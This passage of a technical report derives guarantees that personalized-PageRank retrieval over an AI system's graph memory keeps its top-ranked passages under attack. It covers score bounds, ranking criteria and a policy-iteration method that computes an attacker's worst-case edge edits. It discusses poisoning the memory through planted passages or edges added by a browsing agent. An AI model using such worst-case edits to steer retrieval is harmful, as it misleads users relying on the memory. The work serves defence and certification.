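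One proposal is to write π̃ as a series in powers of the change, compute the first few terms exactly, and bound only the remainder. The relative error of this bound vanishes as the change shrinks. But computing the bound requires the altered matrix T̃, and a certificate has to cover every altered matrix in the threat model. Condition numbers remain attractive because a single one, computed once, applies to all of these matrices.

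### A bound built from the clean scores

A certificate can do better than the general theory because an edge edit changes only S and leaves the restarts alone. The clean and attacked scores satisfy

- π = (1 − c)v + cπS
- π̃ = (1 − c)v + cπ̃S̃

Let E = S̃ − S. Subtracting the equations, then adding and subtracting cπS̃, gives π̃ − π = c(π̃ − π)S̃ + cπE. Moving the terms with π̃ − π to the left and inverting gives

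π̃ − π = cπE(I − cS̃)⁻¹

The product πE records how much of the clean traffic takes a different route because of the edit. The inverse equals I + cS̃ + c²S̃² + …, which follows the redirected walkers through the attacked graph until they restart. Every row of S̃ and its powers sums to 1, so every row of the inverse sums to 1 + c + c² + …, which is 1/(1 − c). Writing E(i) for the row of E at node i, we get

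‖π̃ − π‖₁ ≤ c/(1 − c) · Σ π(i)‖E(i)‖₁

The bound has two simpler versions. Since the scores sum to 1, the sum is at most ‖E‖∞, which gives the bound c/(1 − c) · ‖E‖∞ that Ipsen and Wills prove. Since no row can change by more than 2, the total movement is also at most 2c/(1 − c) times the combined clean score of the altered nodes. This second version requires knowing which nodes the attacker alters, but not how.

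Here is how the three compare for two edits to the four-node graph, with c = 0.5:

| Limit on total movement | S–C added, weight 2 | S–A raised from 3 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| From the largest row change, ‖E‖∞ | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| From the clean scores of the altered nodes | 1.33 | 1.29 |
| From both, node by node | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Actual movement | 0.205 | 0.199 |

The node-by-node bound is the best choice when the threat model limits the diverted share at each node. If new edges divert a share τ of the traffic at node i, the old edges lose τ in total and the new ones gain τ, so ‖E(i)‖₁ is 2τ.

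For the shared memory described earlier, this gives a guarantee that does not depend on the number of edges. The local budget limits the browsing agent to a fifth of the traffic at any existing node with fixed edges. That node's row of S therefore changes by at most 0.4, even if the agent replaces all its old edges with new ones. At c = 0.5, the scores move by at most 0.4 in total, plus an allowance for existing nodes without fixed edges, where the agent may control the whole row. That allowance is at most twice the clean score of those nodes.

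The bound has to use clean scores because nobody knows the attacked ones in advance. For changes to the outgoing links of a single page j, Ipsen and Wills give the limit 2c/(1 − c) · π̃(j), where π̃(j) is the page's score after the change. This limit is correct, but an attacker can raise that score, as the S–C edge does for C. To base a certificate on π̃(j), the operator would first have to find the highest score that any allowed attack could give the page. Exchanging the roles of S and S̃ in the derivation replaces π̃(j) with π(j), which the operator can compute before any attack.

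Because the bound uses clean scores, it can also cover nodes the attacker adds. We can include them in the clean graph in advance as isolated nodes with a score of zero. Their rows of E are then multiplied by zero, so edges among new nodes add nothing to the bound, however many there are. Their edges to existing nodes do count because they change the existing nodes' rows.

Adding an edge to a node in a graph memory can lower that node's score, because an undirected edge also lets walkers leave the node. Ipsen and Wills show that a new link to a page raises that page's score, provided the linking page has no link to itself, but this result does not carry over to undirected edges. When the S–C edge is added, the score of node S falls from 0.644 to 0.640, although walkers can now reach it from C.

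### Changed seeds and computing errors

If an attacker can also change the restart vector, the same derivation gives

‖π̃ − π‖₁ ≤ ‖ṽ − v‖₁ + c/(1 − c) · Σ π(i)‖E(i)‖₁

Ipsen and Wills separately prove a bound for changes to the restart vector v. The bound has no multiplier, so the total change in the scores is never larger than the change in v, whatever the damping. For example, replacing one of five equally weighted seeds changes v by 0.4, so the scores change by at most 0.4 in total.

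In the footballer example, a planted passage with the same weight as the best genuine one would change v by at most 0.033. Sixty such passages would change it by up to 0.99, nearly half the largest possible change.

Errors in the check can also move the computed scores. According to Ipsen and Wills, changing the damping factor by μ moves the scores by at most 2|μ|/(1 − c). An auditor who used 0.50 for a system that runs at 0.51 could be wrong by up to 0.04 in total. Programs usually find π by the power method, which applies T repeatedly to a starting vector. After k rounds, the remaining error is at most 2cᵏ. Bringing this bound below one in a million takes 21 rounds at c = 0.5, 90 at c = 0.85 and 1,444 at c = 0.99. A careful auditor adds the remaining error to the certificate's bound.

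### When a bound is vacuous

Two sets of scores that each sum to 1 can differ by at most 2 in total, so a bound of 2 or more is vacuous because it holds for any attack. If the seeds are fixed, the ceiling drops to 2c, because the restart floors hold 1 − c of the score in place and leave at most c to move from some nodes to others. For the new S–C edge at c = 0.5, this ceiling is 1, so the limits of 1.33 and the condition-number bound of 1.09 are vacuous, but the node-by-node bound of 0.46 is not.

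| Damping factor c | Multiplier c/(1 − c) | Ceiling 2c | Bound if the altered nodes hold 0.05 of the clean score | Bound if an attacker diverts 20% of traffic at every node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.85 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 0.57 | 2.27 (vacuous) |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1.98 | 9.9 (vacuous) | 39.6 (vacuous) |

Ipsen and Wills describe the sensitivity as still low at c = 0.99, where the multiplier is 99. That is reasonable for rounding errors, which remain tiny when multiplied by 99, but an attacker's edits are much larger. For a memory with c = 0.99, the bound would be useful only if the altered nodes held less than 1% of the clean score.

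The bound based on altered nodes falls below the ceiling only if those nodes together hold less than 1 − c of the clean score. The seeds always hold at least that much, so the bound is trivial against an attacker who can edit edges at every seed, however few edges that takes. Limiting the diverted share avoids this problem if the limit is below 1 − c. A nontrivial bound then requires a diverted share below 50% at c = 0.5 and below 15% at c = 0.85.

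Even a bound well below the ceiling can be large compared with the score margins between passages. The average score in the MuSiQue graph is about 0.00001, so a total movement of 0.02 is nearly 2,000 times the score of an average node.

### The same bound from two coupled walkers

Ng, Zheng and Jordan prove almost the same bound in *Link Analysis, Eigenvectors and Stability* without inverting a matrix. Their proof shows why the clean scores appear in the bound.

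One walker moves on the clean graph and another on the attacked graph. Both start at the same node, drawn from the clean scores π. At each step, with probability 1 − c, both restart together at the same node. Otherwise each follows an edge. They take the same edge if they are together at an unaltered node, and choose independently if not. Each walker alone behaves exactly like an ordinary walker on its own graph, so after a long time their positions follow π and π̃, respectively.

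Let d(t) be the probability that the walkers are apart after t steps, and let P be the combined clean score of the altered nodes. The walkers can be apart at the next step only if neither restarts, which has probability c, and if they either were apart already or were together at an altered node. The clean walker is at an altered node with probability P. This gives

d(t + 1) ≤ c(d(t) + P)

Since d starts at zero, it never exceeds cP/(1 − c). By the coupling lemma, if two random positions differ with probability at most d, the total difference between their distributions is at most 2d. The total movement is therefore at most 2cP/(1 − c), as before. Ng and colleagues give a weaker limit, 2P/(1 − c), which is twice as large at c = 0.5. They restart the walkers at a uniformly chosen page, but the argument works for any restart vector that both walkers share.

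The proof can also give a tighter bound, because two walkers who are together at an altered node do not have to choose independently. If the edit diverts a share τ of the traffic at node i, they can take the same edge with probability 1 − τ. Replacing P with the sum of τπ(i) over the altered nodes then recovers the node-by-node bound.

*Stable Algorithms for Link Analysis*, a companion paper by Ng, Zheng and Jordan, gives a rougher version that is easy to remember. Suppose a walker always takes exactly 1/(1 − c) steps between restarts. At each step it has a chance P of being at an altered node, so its chance of meeting one during the trip is at most P/(1 − c). If it meets none, the attack doesn't change its trip. A trip lasts 2 steps at c = 0.5 and 100 at c = 0.99, so the walker has far more chances to meet an altered node when c is high.

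### Deleting papers from Cora

Ng and colleagues tested PageRank alongside HITS, an older ranking method that gives each page an authority score and a hub score. A page has high authority if good hubs link to it, and it is a good hub if it links to pages with high authority. They ranked the machine-learning papers in Cora by their citations. Then they made five copies of the data, deleted a random 30% of the papers from each and ranked the rest again.

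PageRank's rankings hardly changed, and its top ten papers all stayed in the top eleven in every copy. HITS rankings varied much more. In three of the copies, the paper that had ranked fourth fell to 52nd, 20th and 23rd, and the one that had ranked eighth fell as low as 316th. A well-known paper on neural networks by Rumelhart and colleagues rose from 2,060th to first in one copy and second in two others.

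The deletions were random, so the test measures ordinary reliability. An attacker who chose what to delete could do more damage. PageRank also showed some instability in some tests on web searches, and the researchers did not conclude that it is always stable or that HITS never is.

The behaviour of HITS has a precise explanation. Its authority scores are the principal eigenvector of the matrix MᵀM, where M records which page links to which. This eigenvector is stable if the eigengap δ, the difference between the two largest eigenvalues, is large. Ng and colleagues prove that if no page has more than d outgoing links, and someone adds or deletes at most k links on one page, the authority vector moves by at most ε (in ordinary Euclidean distance) whenever

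k < (√(d + α) − √d)², with α = εδ/(4 + √2 ε)

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the condition allows changes to up to seven links when the eigengap is 1,000, but none when it is 3. A converse theorem shows that when the eigengap is small, there is always a change of about that size that turns the eigenvector in a completely different direction.

In one example, 100 pages link to Al Gore's campaign site and 103 link to George W. Bush's. The eigengap is 3, and HITS gives all the authority to the Bush site. If five new pages link to both sites, the two end up with nearly equal authority. HITS has no restarts to fix part of the score, so its stability depends entirely on the graph, and an attacker can look for graphs with a small eigengap.

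### Changing the algorithm to limit sensitivity

An operator who finds the bound too weak can change the ranking method instead of the threat model. Ng and colleagues did this for HITS by adding restarts. In their Randomized HITS, a walker alternates between following links forwards and backwards, and sometimes jumps to a random page. In the Cora test, its ten highest-ranked papers stayed in the top ten in all five copies. But the method also changes which papers rank highly. Randomized HITS ranks Judea Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* third, while the original HITS ranked it 2,222nd and gave most of the top places to work on genetic algorithms. The new ranking looks better here, though its stability alone does not show that it is.

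The easiest way to tighten the bound for personalized PageRank is to lower c. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts the multiplier c/(1 − c) from 1 to 0.25. But a lower c also keeps walkers closer to the seeds, which weakens the multi-step search the graph was built for. In the four-node graph, the same change reduces the score of B, one step from the seed, from 0.092 to 0.042, and the score of C, two steps away, from 0.023 to 0.004.

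A more selective method comes from research on differential privacy, a standard that requires published results to depend very little on any one record, such as a single edge in a social network. Algorithms normally meet this standard by adding random noise, and they need less noise when the calculation is less sensitive to single edges. *Differentially Private Graph Learning via Sensitivity-Bounded Personalized PageRank* (Epasto, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2022) describes an approximate version of the scores with a proven limit on the effect of any one edge. The algorithm spreads score outwards from the seed in a series of pushes and caps the amount that can flow along each edge.

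Such a limit would be convenient for a certificate, even without the noise. If one edge change can move the scores by at most σ in any graph, then m changes can move them by at most mσ, whichever nodes the attacker alters.

The cap makes the scores less accurate. Epasto and colleagues prove that their scores are close to the usual ones when nodes have many edges. At a node with few edges, each edge carries a large part of the traffic, so the cap removes more of it.

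A simplified cap on the four-node graph shows how much capping can distort the clean scores. Under this cap, each unit of edge weight can carry at most 0.05 of score in either direction, and any excess is lost. On the clean graph, the edges at the seed would normally carry 0.08 per unit, so the cap takes effect there. A's score falls from 0.241 to 0.150, B's from 0.092 to 0.057 and C's from 0.023 to 0.014. Adding the S–C edge of weight 2 now moves the scores by a total of 0.158 instead of 0.205. But the cap itself has already moved the clean scores by 0.189, much more than the 0.047 by which it reduces the edge's effect, and C still overtakes B. Many seeds in a real memory are just as lightly connected, including four of the five in the HotpotQA question.

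## From a score bound to a guarantee about the top k

Suppose β is a bound on how far any allowed change can move the scores in total. If the clean score of item i exceeds that of item j by more than β, no allowed change can put j ahead of i. Ipsen, in *The Mathematics Behind Google’s PageRank*, calls this the ordinal ranking criterion and credits it to Kirkland. Ipsen applies it to errors in computing PageRank, but it also holds for attacks because the proof uses only a bound on the distance between two sets of scores.

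After an attack, the lead of i over j has shrunk by the score that i lost plus the score that j gained. Both amounts are part of the total movement, so together they cannot exceed β. Hence

π̃(i) − π̃(j) ≥ π(i) − π(j) − β

and the right-hand side is positive whenever the clean lead is larger than β.

The threshold cannot be lower if β is all we know. Scores always sum to 1, so the total score that some nodes lose equals the total that others gain, and each total is at most β/2. An attack that moved β/2 from node i to node j would turn a lead of exactly β into a tie. The order would then depend on how the program breaks ties, so the criterion requires a lead of more than β.

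The order can stay the same even when the criterion is not met. Ipsen gives the example of four pages with scores 0.23, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. The approximation 0.27, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23 is off by at most 0.04, yet it reverses the order. The approximation 0, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.997 is off by 0.727 for the last page but gets the order right.

### One comparison for the whole selection

Write x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … for the clean scores of the ranked items, from highest to lowest. The smallest lead of any selected item over any item left out is the one between xₖ and xₖ₊₁, so the top-k set is safe if

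xₖ > xₖ₊₁ + β

For a top five in the MuSiQue graph, one subtraction therefore replaces all 58,255 comparisons.

Ipsen derives two other guarantees from the criterion. An item keeps its exact rank if it trails the item just above it and leads the item just below it, each by more than β. If either immediate neighbour is too close, we can compare the item with others further away to prove that its rank stays within a range, which Ipsen calls a bucket. For example, if the third-ranked passage trails the first by more than β and leads the sixth by more than β, its rank after any allowed attack is between 2 and 5.

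In retrieval, the lower end of the bucket often matters most. If an answer depends on the third-ranked passage, a lead of more than β over the sixth is enough to keep that passage in the top five. The third passage has this certificate even when the fifth and sixth are nearly tied and the top five as a set has none.

A certificate for the full set also requires β to be small in absolute terms. All k selected scores must exceed β, and they cannot sum to more than 1, so β must be below 1/k, or 0.2 for a top five. If the walk never restarts at a passage, the passage scores sum to at most c, and the limit falls to c/k, which is 0.1 for a top five at c = 0.5. The shared-memory threat model, with its cap of a fifth of the traffic at each node, gave a β of at least 0.4, which is too large to certify any top-five set, however well the passages match the question. The node-by-node bound could certify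 one only if the cap were below 5%.

Single items can do better, because pushing an item out of the top k usually means lifting several rivals above it. The attacker has only β/2 of gained score to share among them. Suppose the leading passage has a score of 0.30 and the next five have 0.05 each. The criterion protects its first place only while β is below 0.25. To remove it from the top five, an attacker who takes β/2 from it must still raise all five rivals by 0.25 − β/2 each. This is impossible if 5(0.25 − β/2) > β/2, which holds for every β below 0.417. In general, the item at rank m stays in the top k if

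Σ max(0, xₘ − xⱼ − β/2) > β/2

where j runs from m + 1 to k + 1. This refinement is a derivation made here, and Ipsen's criterion is the special case in which a single rival is enough to push the item out.

All of this assumes that the system sorts by π. If it sums the scores of the memory units in each session, as *Where to Look and What to Use* does, the same β still applies, because summing within separate groups cannot increase the total change in the scores. If it adds λ times the walk's score to a fixed similarity score, a lead of more than λβ in the combined score is enough. GAAMA also divides by the largest walk score, which an attacker may be able to change, so its certificate must also allow for changes in the divisor.

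### How well the criterion separates real scores

Ipsen reports tests, from joint work with Wills, on two web graphs. The criterion gave these results:

| | 9,914 nodes | 3,148,440 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes with a proven exact rank | 32% | 0.76% |
| Proven exact ranks among the top 100 | 79 | 100 |
| Lowest rank proven | 9,215 | 151,794 |
| Number of buckets | 4,307 | 34,911 |
| Share of nodes in the last bucket | 7% | 95% |

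These figures account only for numerical error, since neither graph was attacked. β covered the error left when the power method stopped, plus rounding error. Ipsen puts the rounding error of one step at roughly 10⁻¹⁶ times the largest number of links into any page. An attacker's β would usually be many orders of magnitude larger, and raising β can only reduce the number of ranks certified. The percentages are therefore best read as an optimistic limit on what could be certified for these graphs under attack.

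Still, the criterion works best at the top of the list. In the larger graph, it proved the rank of every page in the top 100 but left 95% of all pages in one bucket at the bottom. The average score there is about 0.0000003, so most scores are too close to separate. A retriever that reads five passages needs only one clear gap near the top.

Ipsen also warns against the common shortcut of stopping the computation once the ranking no longer changes. Two successive rounds can give the same wrong ranking, and further rounds can make a correct ranking wrong. An auditor should therefore compute β for the final scores instead of trusting a ranking because it has stopped changing.

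### Small shifts and mass reversals

A small β limits how much the scores change, but it doesn't limit how many pairs of items swap order. The definition of rank stability comes from the work of Borodin, Roberts and colleagues, whose *Link Analysis Ranking* sets out a framework for studying link-based ranking algorithms. *Rank-Stability and Rank-Similarity of Link-Based Web Ranking Algorithms* (Lempel and Moran, 2004) applies that definition to PageRank.

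The distance between two rankings of N pages is the number of pairs they put in opposite orders, divided by N². For example, the scores (2, 4, 6, 8) and (2, 9, 5, 3) put three pairs of pages in opposite orders, so their distance is 3/16. An algorithm is rank-stable if, for any fixed number of edge changes, the largest possible distance between the rankings before and after the changes shrinks to zero as N grows.

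PageRank fails this test. In Lempel and Moran's construction, a central page exchanges links with every other page. Page H₁ links to a first group of n pages, and page H₂ links to a second group of n other pages. Page X₁ links to H₁, and page X₂ links to H₂. The last page, Y, links to H₁.

X₁, X₂ and Y have equal scores, since each receives only one link, from the centre. Two of these pages link to H₁ and one links to H₂, so H₁ has the higher score and passes more on. Every page in the first group therefore outranks every page in the second. Redirecting Y's link from H₁ to H₂ takes one deletion and one addition, and every page in the second group then outranks every page in the first. This reverses n² pairs out of (2n + 6)², a fraction that approaches 1/4 instead of zero. Y ranks below every page in both groups.

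Although the scores are provably stable, a million pairs can reverse because they were all almost tied. With n = 1,000, c = 0.5 and restarts spread evenly over all pages, Y has a score of about 0.00033. The node-by-node bound limits the total movement to the same 0.00033, and the actual movement is about 0.00025. But a page in the first group leads one in the second by only 0.00000004, so even this small movement is enough to reverse their order. The ordinal criterion correctly certifies none of these leads. If the 2,000 pages were passages in a memory, redirecting one link would replace the entire top five.

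Undirected graphs with restarts at a single seed can behave the same way. Suppose a seed connects to one entity with weight 1.01 and to another with weight 1.00, and each entity connects to 1,000 passages of its own with weight 1. Every passage of the first entity then outranks every passage of the second. Raising the weight between the seed and the second entity from 1.00 to 1.02 reverses the order of all one million pairs of passages from different entities, although at c = 0.5 the scores change by less than 0.005 in total.

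Lempel and Moran note that their worst-case result may not describe a typical web graph. Their measure also gives a reversal near the bottom the same weight as one at the top, though they argue that a more selective measure would not make PageRank stable, since whole halves of the ranking change places. The measure is also weak for retrieval, because an attack that lifts five items from the bottom of the list to the top reverses only about 5N pairs, a fraction of 5/N, which shrinks to zero as N grows. Even a rank-stable algorithm, which PageRank is not, could therefore let an attacker choose the whole top five.

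Near-ties can reverse even when no edges change. Bressan and Peserico (2010), in *Choose the damping, choose the ranking?*, prove that in some graphs of about two million nodes, changing the damping factor from 0.850 to 0.851 reverses the order of the top 1,000. A system that reads only the top five would then get five different items, even though the set of 1,000 is the same. They also prove that for any interval of damping factors, however narrow, there is a graph whose top k items appear in every possible order as the damping factor varies within that interval. Testing a few values therefore doesn't prove that the order holds for the values in between, and the same caution applies to testing a few edge weights.

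By contrast, Bressan and Peserico found rankings relatively stable in two real graphs, a snapshot of the Italian web with 41 million nodes and a citation network with 0.7 million. They studied changes in damping, not attacks on edges, but their finding suggests that the extreme constructions are uncommon in practice. An operator cannot tell from either result whether a particular question has near-ties at fifth place, but can tell from the margin, which takes almost no computation.

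### Edges that cannot demote their target

Some edge changes can be ruled out as threats without any bound on their size. A new one-way link raises the score of the page it leads to, and Chien, Dwork and colleagues (2004) prove in *Link Evolution* that it also cannot make that page fall below any page it already outranked. Their result holds for Markov chains in which every node can reach every other, as in PageRank when the walker can restart anywhere.

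For pages j and k, the proof compares the chance that a walker who leaves j reaches k before returning to j with the chance that a walker who leaves k reaches j before returning to k. Page j has the higher score exactly when the first chance is smaller. A new link into j takes walkers straight to j, so it cannot raise the first chance or lower the second, and if j scored higher than k before the link was added, it still does.

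Applying the theorem once per link extends it to any number of new links into the same page. So in a graph with one-way edges, a threat model used to certify an item's lead could leave out new links into that item.

Most graph memories use undirected edges, which make the exemption unsafe because a new edge to an item also leads out of it. Boldi, Furia and Vigna (2022), in *Monotonicity in Undirected Networks*, show that for every damping factor between 0 and 1 there are graphs in which a new edge lowers both the score and the rank of one of its endpoints. The endpoint that drops can be the less important of the two, because a node with few edges sends a large part of its score along a new edge, while a node with many edges sends back only a small part of its own.

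Violations occur in a real graph of about two million film actors, where an edge joins two actors who appeared in the same film. With c = 0.85, about 4% of the new edges tested caused a violation. For instance, a joint film would raise Meryl Streep's score and lower Yasuhiro Tsushima's. The sample mixed random pairs with pairs chosen from the top and bottom of the ranking, so the 4% is not an estimate for random edges.

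*Semi-Monotonicity for Spectral Centrality Measures* (Boldi, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) settles the question this left open by showing that the two endpoints cannot both lose. If all scores are nonzero, at least one endpoint gains score and at least one stays ahead of every other node it already outscored, for any damping factor and any restart vector. The paper also shows that if one endpoint sends more than 1/c times as much score along the new edge as it gets back, the other endpoint always gains.

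That theorem is for unweighted edges, but the four-node graph shows the same pattern. When the S–C edge has weight 2, node S sends C a score of about 0.107 and gets back about 0.042. The ratio is 2.6, which is more than 1/c = 2, and C gains score while S loses a little.

The condition about nonzero scores matters for memories because an attacker may connect a node that the walk could not reach before. Boldi and colleagues give an example with a damping factor of c = 0.98 and restarts at one node, in which a third node overtakes both ends of the new edge. In that graph, this happens only when the damping factor is above about 0.96, and HippoRAG 2 uses 0.5.

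For a certificate, the main limitation is that these theorems protect only the endpoints of the new edge. In the four-node graph, B drops out of the selection even though the new edge doesn't touch it.

### The four-node graph at every weight

We can now check how much the ordinal criterion gives away by comparing it with the exact answer. Take the four-node graph again, with c = 0.5, and add an undirected edge S–C of weight w. The new edge diverts a share w/(4 + w) of the traffic at S and w/(1 + w) of the traffic at C. The node-by-node bound is therefore

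β(w) = 2w/(4 + w) · 0.644 + 2w/(1 + w) · 0.023

At w = 1, the bound is 0.257 + 0.023 = 0.280, while the scores actually move by 0.124. The bound exceeds A's clean lead over B, which is 0.149, so it does not certify first place for A. A still stays first, with a score of 0.191 against 0.085 for B and C, which tie for second.

The table gives the range of weights for which three guarantees hold. The middle column shows what the ordinal criterion could certify if β were the exact movement instead of a bound on it.

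| Guarantee | Certified by the bound | Certified if β were exact | Actually true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stays first | w < 0.47 | w < 1.28 | w < 2.65 |
| A and B stay the top two | w < 0.20 | w < 0.49 | w < 1 |
| A stays in the top two | w < 0.73 | w < 2.21 | Any weight |

The method is more conservative than necessary for two reasons. First, the bound at w = 1 is a little over twice the actual movement. Second, the criterion assumes that all of the movement goes from the leading item to its rival. At w = 1, A's lead over B shrinks by only 0.043, because B also loses score and C gains everything that the others lose. A tighter bound on total movement would fix the first problem, but the second requires a separate worst-case calculation for each lead.

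The refinement for single items raises the certified weight in the last row slightly, from 0.73 to 0.84, because an attacker who wants A out of the top two has to lift both B and C above it. But A would stay in the top two at any weight, since the new edge can never lift B above A. A method based only on the total movement cannot account for this.

### A guarantee without an edge budget

The ordinal criterion is useless at c = 0.5 against an attacker who can change any number of edges, because the scores could move by up to 2c = 1 and no item can lead another by more than 1. The restart floor does not depend on the edges, so it still holds. It gives the following guarantee, which is derived here and is not a published theorem.

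If the restart vector is fixed and item i has a restart floor above 1/(k + 1), then i stays in the top k however the edges change. If i dropped out, at least k other items would have scores no lower than i's, which is above 1/(k + 1). The scores of i and those k items would then sum to more than 1, which is impossible because all the scores sum to exactly 1. The argument also covers new nodes, as long as the walk never restarts at them.

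The floor is (1 − c)v(i), so the condition is

v(i) > 1 / ((k + 1)(1 − c))

For k = 5 and c = 0.5, the item needs more than a third of the restart probability, and at most two items can have that much at once.

The requirement is lower if the rest of the restart probability belongs to nodes that do not compete for a place in the top k, such as phrase nodes in a memory system that retrieves passages. The attacker can then redistribute only a fraction c of the total score, and must use it to raise k rivals that have no floor above item i. Item i is safe if k times its floor, (1 − c)v(i), exceeds c, or equivalently if v(i) > c/(k(1 − c)).

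| Items retrieved (k) | c = 0.5, any other seeds | c = 0.5, other seeds not ranked | c = 0.85, any other seeds | c = 0.85, other seeds not ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.20 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Each number is the restart probability that an item must exceed. At c = 0.85 and k = 5, even an item with all the restart probability has a floor of only 0.15, which is below 1/6.

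HippoRAG 2's passages are far below these thresholds. In the footballer example, the best passage has a floor of at most 0.0081, about a twentieth of the 0.167 that the general rule requires. A system like AtomMem, which restarts at the facts it ranks, is more likely to meet them, because one well-matched fact may receive a large part of the restart probability.

The guarantee fails if an attacker can change the seeds freely, but it can still hold if the changes are small. If the entries of v can change by δ in total, v(i) can fall by at most δ/2. With δ = 0.1 and c = 0.5, an item in a top-five memory would need v(i) above 0.383 instead of 0.333.

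Floors also improve the ordinal criterion when there is an edge budget, since an item cannot lose more than the part of its score above its floor. Suppose a selected item has a score of 0.12 and a floor of 0.10, the best excluded item has a score of 0.05, and β is 0.08. The lead of 0.07 is too small to meet the criterion. But the excluded item can gain at most β/2, which takes it to 0.09, and the selected item cannot fall below 0.10, so it stays in the top k.

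An item with a third of the restart probability already matches the question very strongly, so plain embedding search might well have found it without the graph. The passages that justify building a graph, like the one that names the footballer's county, are often a step or two away from the seeds. Their score floor is low or zero, so guaranteeing them a place in the prompt requires limiting how an attacker can change the edges.

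## Computing the worst case over allowed edges

A more precise certificate than the ordinal criterion uses the smallest lead that the higher-ranked item in each pair can have across all allowed choices of edges. Trying every graph is infeasible, but for many threat models a standard planning method finds this minimum exactly in little more time than it takes to compute the scores.

### Turning a lead into a reward

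Suppose the walker collects a reward r(i) at every visit to node i. The average reward per step is Σ π(i)r(i), a linear function of the scores. Setting r to −1 at A, +1 at C and 0 everywhere else makes this average π(C) − π(A), the negative of A's lead over C. An attacker who wants C to overtake A chooses edges to maximize this difference.

This problem is a Markov decision process, a model in which a system moves randomly between states and the action chosen in each state sets the probabilities of the next move. Here the states are nodes, and an action is a choice of which fragile edges leaving a node are present.

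Csáji, Jungers and Blondel (2009), in *PageRank Optimization by Edge Selection*, proved that a computer can find the highest or lowest possible score of a single node in polynomial time. They use the fact that a node's score is 1 divided by the average number of steps a walker takes to return to it, so the highest score comes from the quickest return. Each fragile edge at a node doubles the number of actions there. To avoid this difficulty, they place an auxiliary node in the middle of each fragile edge, where the only two actions are to let the walker through or send it back.

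A walker that draws a closed edge is sent back to draw again, so closed edges don't affect the final probabilities. For example, suppose a node has three fixed edges, one open fragile edge and one closed fragile edge. Each draw picks each of the five edges with probability 1/5. After any redraws, the walker takes each of the four open edges with probability 1/4, as if the closed edge did not exist.

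Fercoq, Akian and colleagues (2010), in *Ergodic Control and Polyhedral approaches to PageRank Optimization*, extended the result from one node's score to any linear function of the scores, which is what a lead requires. They studied how a webmaster should choose links when some are obligatory, some optional and some forbidden. If the rules for each page are separate, their iterative method shrinks the error by a factor of c each round, regardless of the number of pages. Finding the best links then takes only about log n times as much computation as computing PageRank for n pages.

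### Policy iteration, line by line

Bojchevski and Günnemann used this idea to certify node classifiers. Their algorithm takes a clean graph, a set of fragile edges, and a reward and local budget b_v for each node v. Flipping a fragile edge adds it if the clean graph lacks it and removes it otherwise.

1. Start with any set of flips, for example none.
2. Solve (I − cS̃)x = r on the graph with those flips. The entry x(i) is the total reward a walker starting at i expects to collect before the next restart.
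3. For every fragile edge from i to j, compute x(j) − (x(i) − r(i))/c. Reverse the sign if the edge is in the clean graph.
4. At each node v, keep the edges with the highest positive results, up to b_v of them.
5. Apply these flips to the clean graph and go back to step 2. Stop when the set of flips no longer changes.

Step 3 compares x(j) with the average of x over i's current neighbours. A walker at i collects r(i) and then, with probability c, moves to a neighbour, so x(i) equals r(i) plus c times that average, and the average is therefore (x(i) − r(i))/c. Adding an edge from i to j helps the attacker if x(j) is above the average, and removing an existing one helps if x(j) is below it.

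Step 4 finds an improvement whenever some allowed combination of flips at node i gives one, even though it looks greedy. Let m be the current average of x(j) over the neighbours j of node i. The chosen flips give node i the allowed set of neighbours with the largest sum of x(j) − m. For the current neighbours this sum is zero, by the definition of an average. If the largest sum is positive, the new neighbours have an average above m and the attacker gains. If it is zero, no allowed set has an average above m.

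When no node can improve, no other allowed graph gives a higher expected reward from any starting node. Each earlier round improves the attack, and there are finitely many graphs, so the algorithm stops at the exact worst case. This argument assumes that every node keeps at least one edge and that the options at one node do not depend on the choices at another. Local budgets meet the second condition.

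The worst edges are the same for every query because the final x is as high as possible at all nodes at once. The smallest lead for a restart vector v is −(1 − c) Σ v(i)x(i), so changing v only changes how much each entry of x counts.

Bojchevski and Günnemann use the differences between two classes' scores as rewards. Their classifier scores each node from its own text, then averages these scores over the graph with personalized PageRank. A node's label is safe if its class keeps a positive margin over every other class in the worst case. Their theorem allows any rewards, but they do not apply it to rankings. This report therefore derives the use of +1 and −1 as rewards for a pair of ranked items, as well as the ranking certificates below.

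### The four-node graph again

Suppose that the only fragile edge in the four-node graph is a one-way edge from S to C with weight 1, and that c is 0.5. A's clean lead over C is 0.218.

With no flips, step 2 gives x = −0.437 at S, −1.218 at A, 0.161 at B and 1.080 at C. The average over the neighbours of S is −0.437/0.5 = −0.874. The new edge scores 1.080 + 0.874 = 1.954, so the algorithm adds it. Solving again gives −0.195 at S and 1.115 at C. The edge now scores 1.504, which is still positive, so the set of flips stays the same and the algorithm stops.

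The smallest possible lead is 0.5 × 0.195, or 0.097. Since this is positive, A always stays ahead of C. The bound on total movement cannot prove this, because it allows a shift of up to 0.257, which is more than the clean lead.

The comparison is fairer for the undirected edge S–C from the earlier sections. Policy iteration treats it as two one-way edges that the attacker can add separately. The table shows the weights for which each method certifies three guarantees.

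| Guarantee | Bound on total movement | Policy iteration | Actually true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stays first | w < 0.47 | w < 2.38 | w < 2.65 |
| A and B stay the top two | w < 0.20 | w < 1 | w < 1 |
| A stays in the top two | w < 0.84 | w < 3.25 | Any weight |

For the pair {A, B}, policy iteration reaches the true limit because both directions of the edge help C overtake B. For the other two guarantees, the attacker does better with S→C alone, since an undirected edge also lets walkers at C move to S instead of B. Without that return route, a heavy S→C edge can lift both B and C above A, which no undirected S–C edge can do.

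### Why a global budget is hard

Under a global budget, each edge change made at one node leaves fewer for the others, so step 4 can no longer treat each node separately. Csáji and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard under a different constraint, where certain pairs of edges cannot both be present. They conjectured that it is also NP-hard when the number of active edges is limited.

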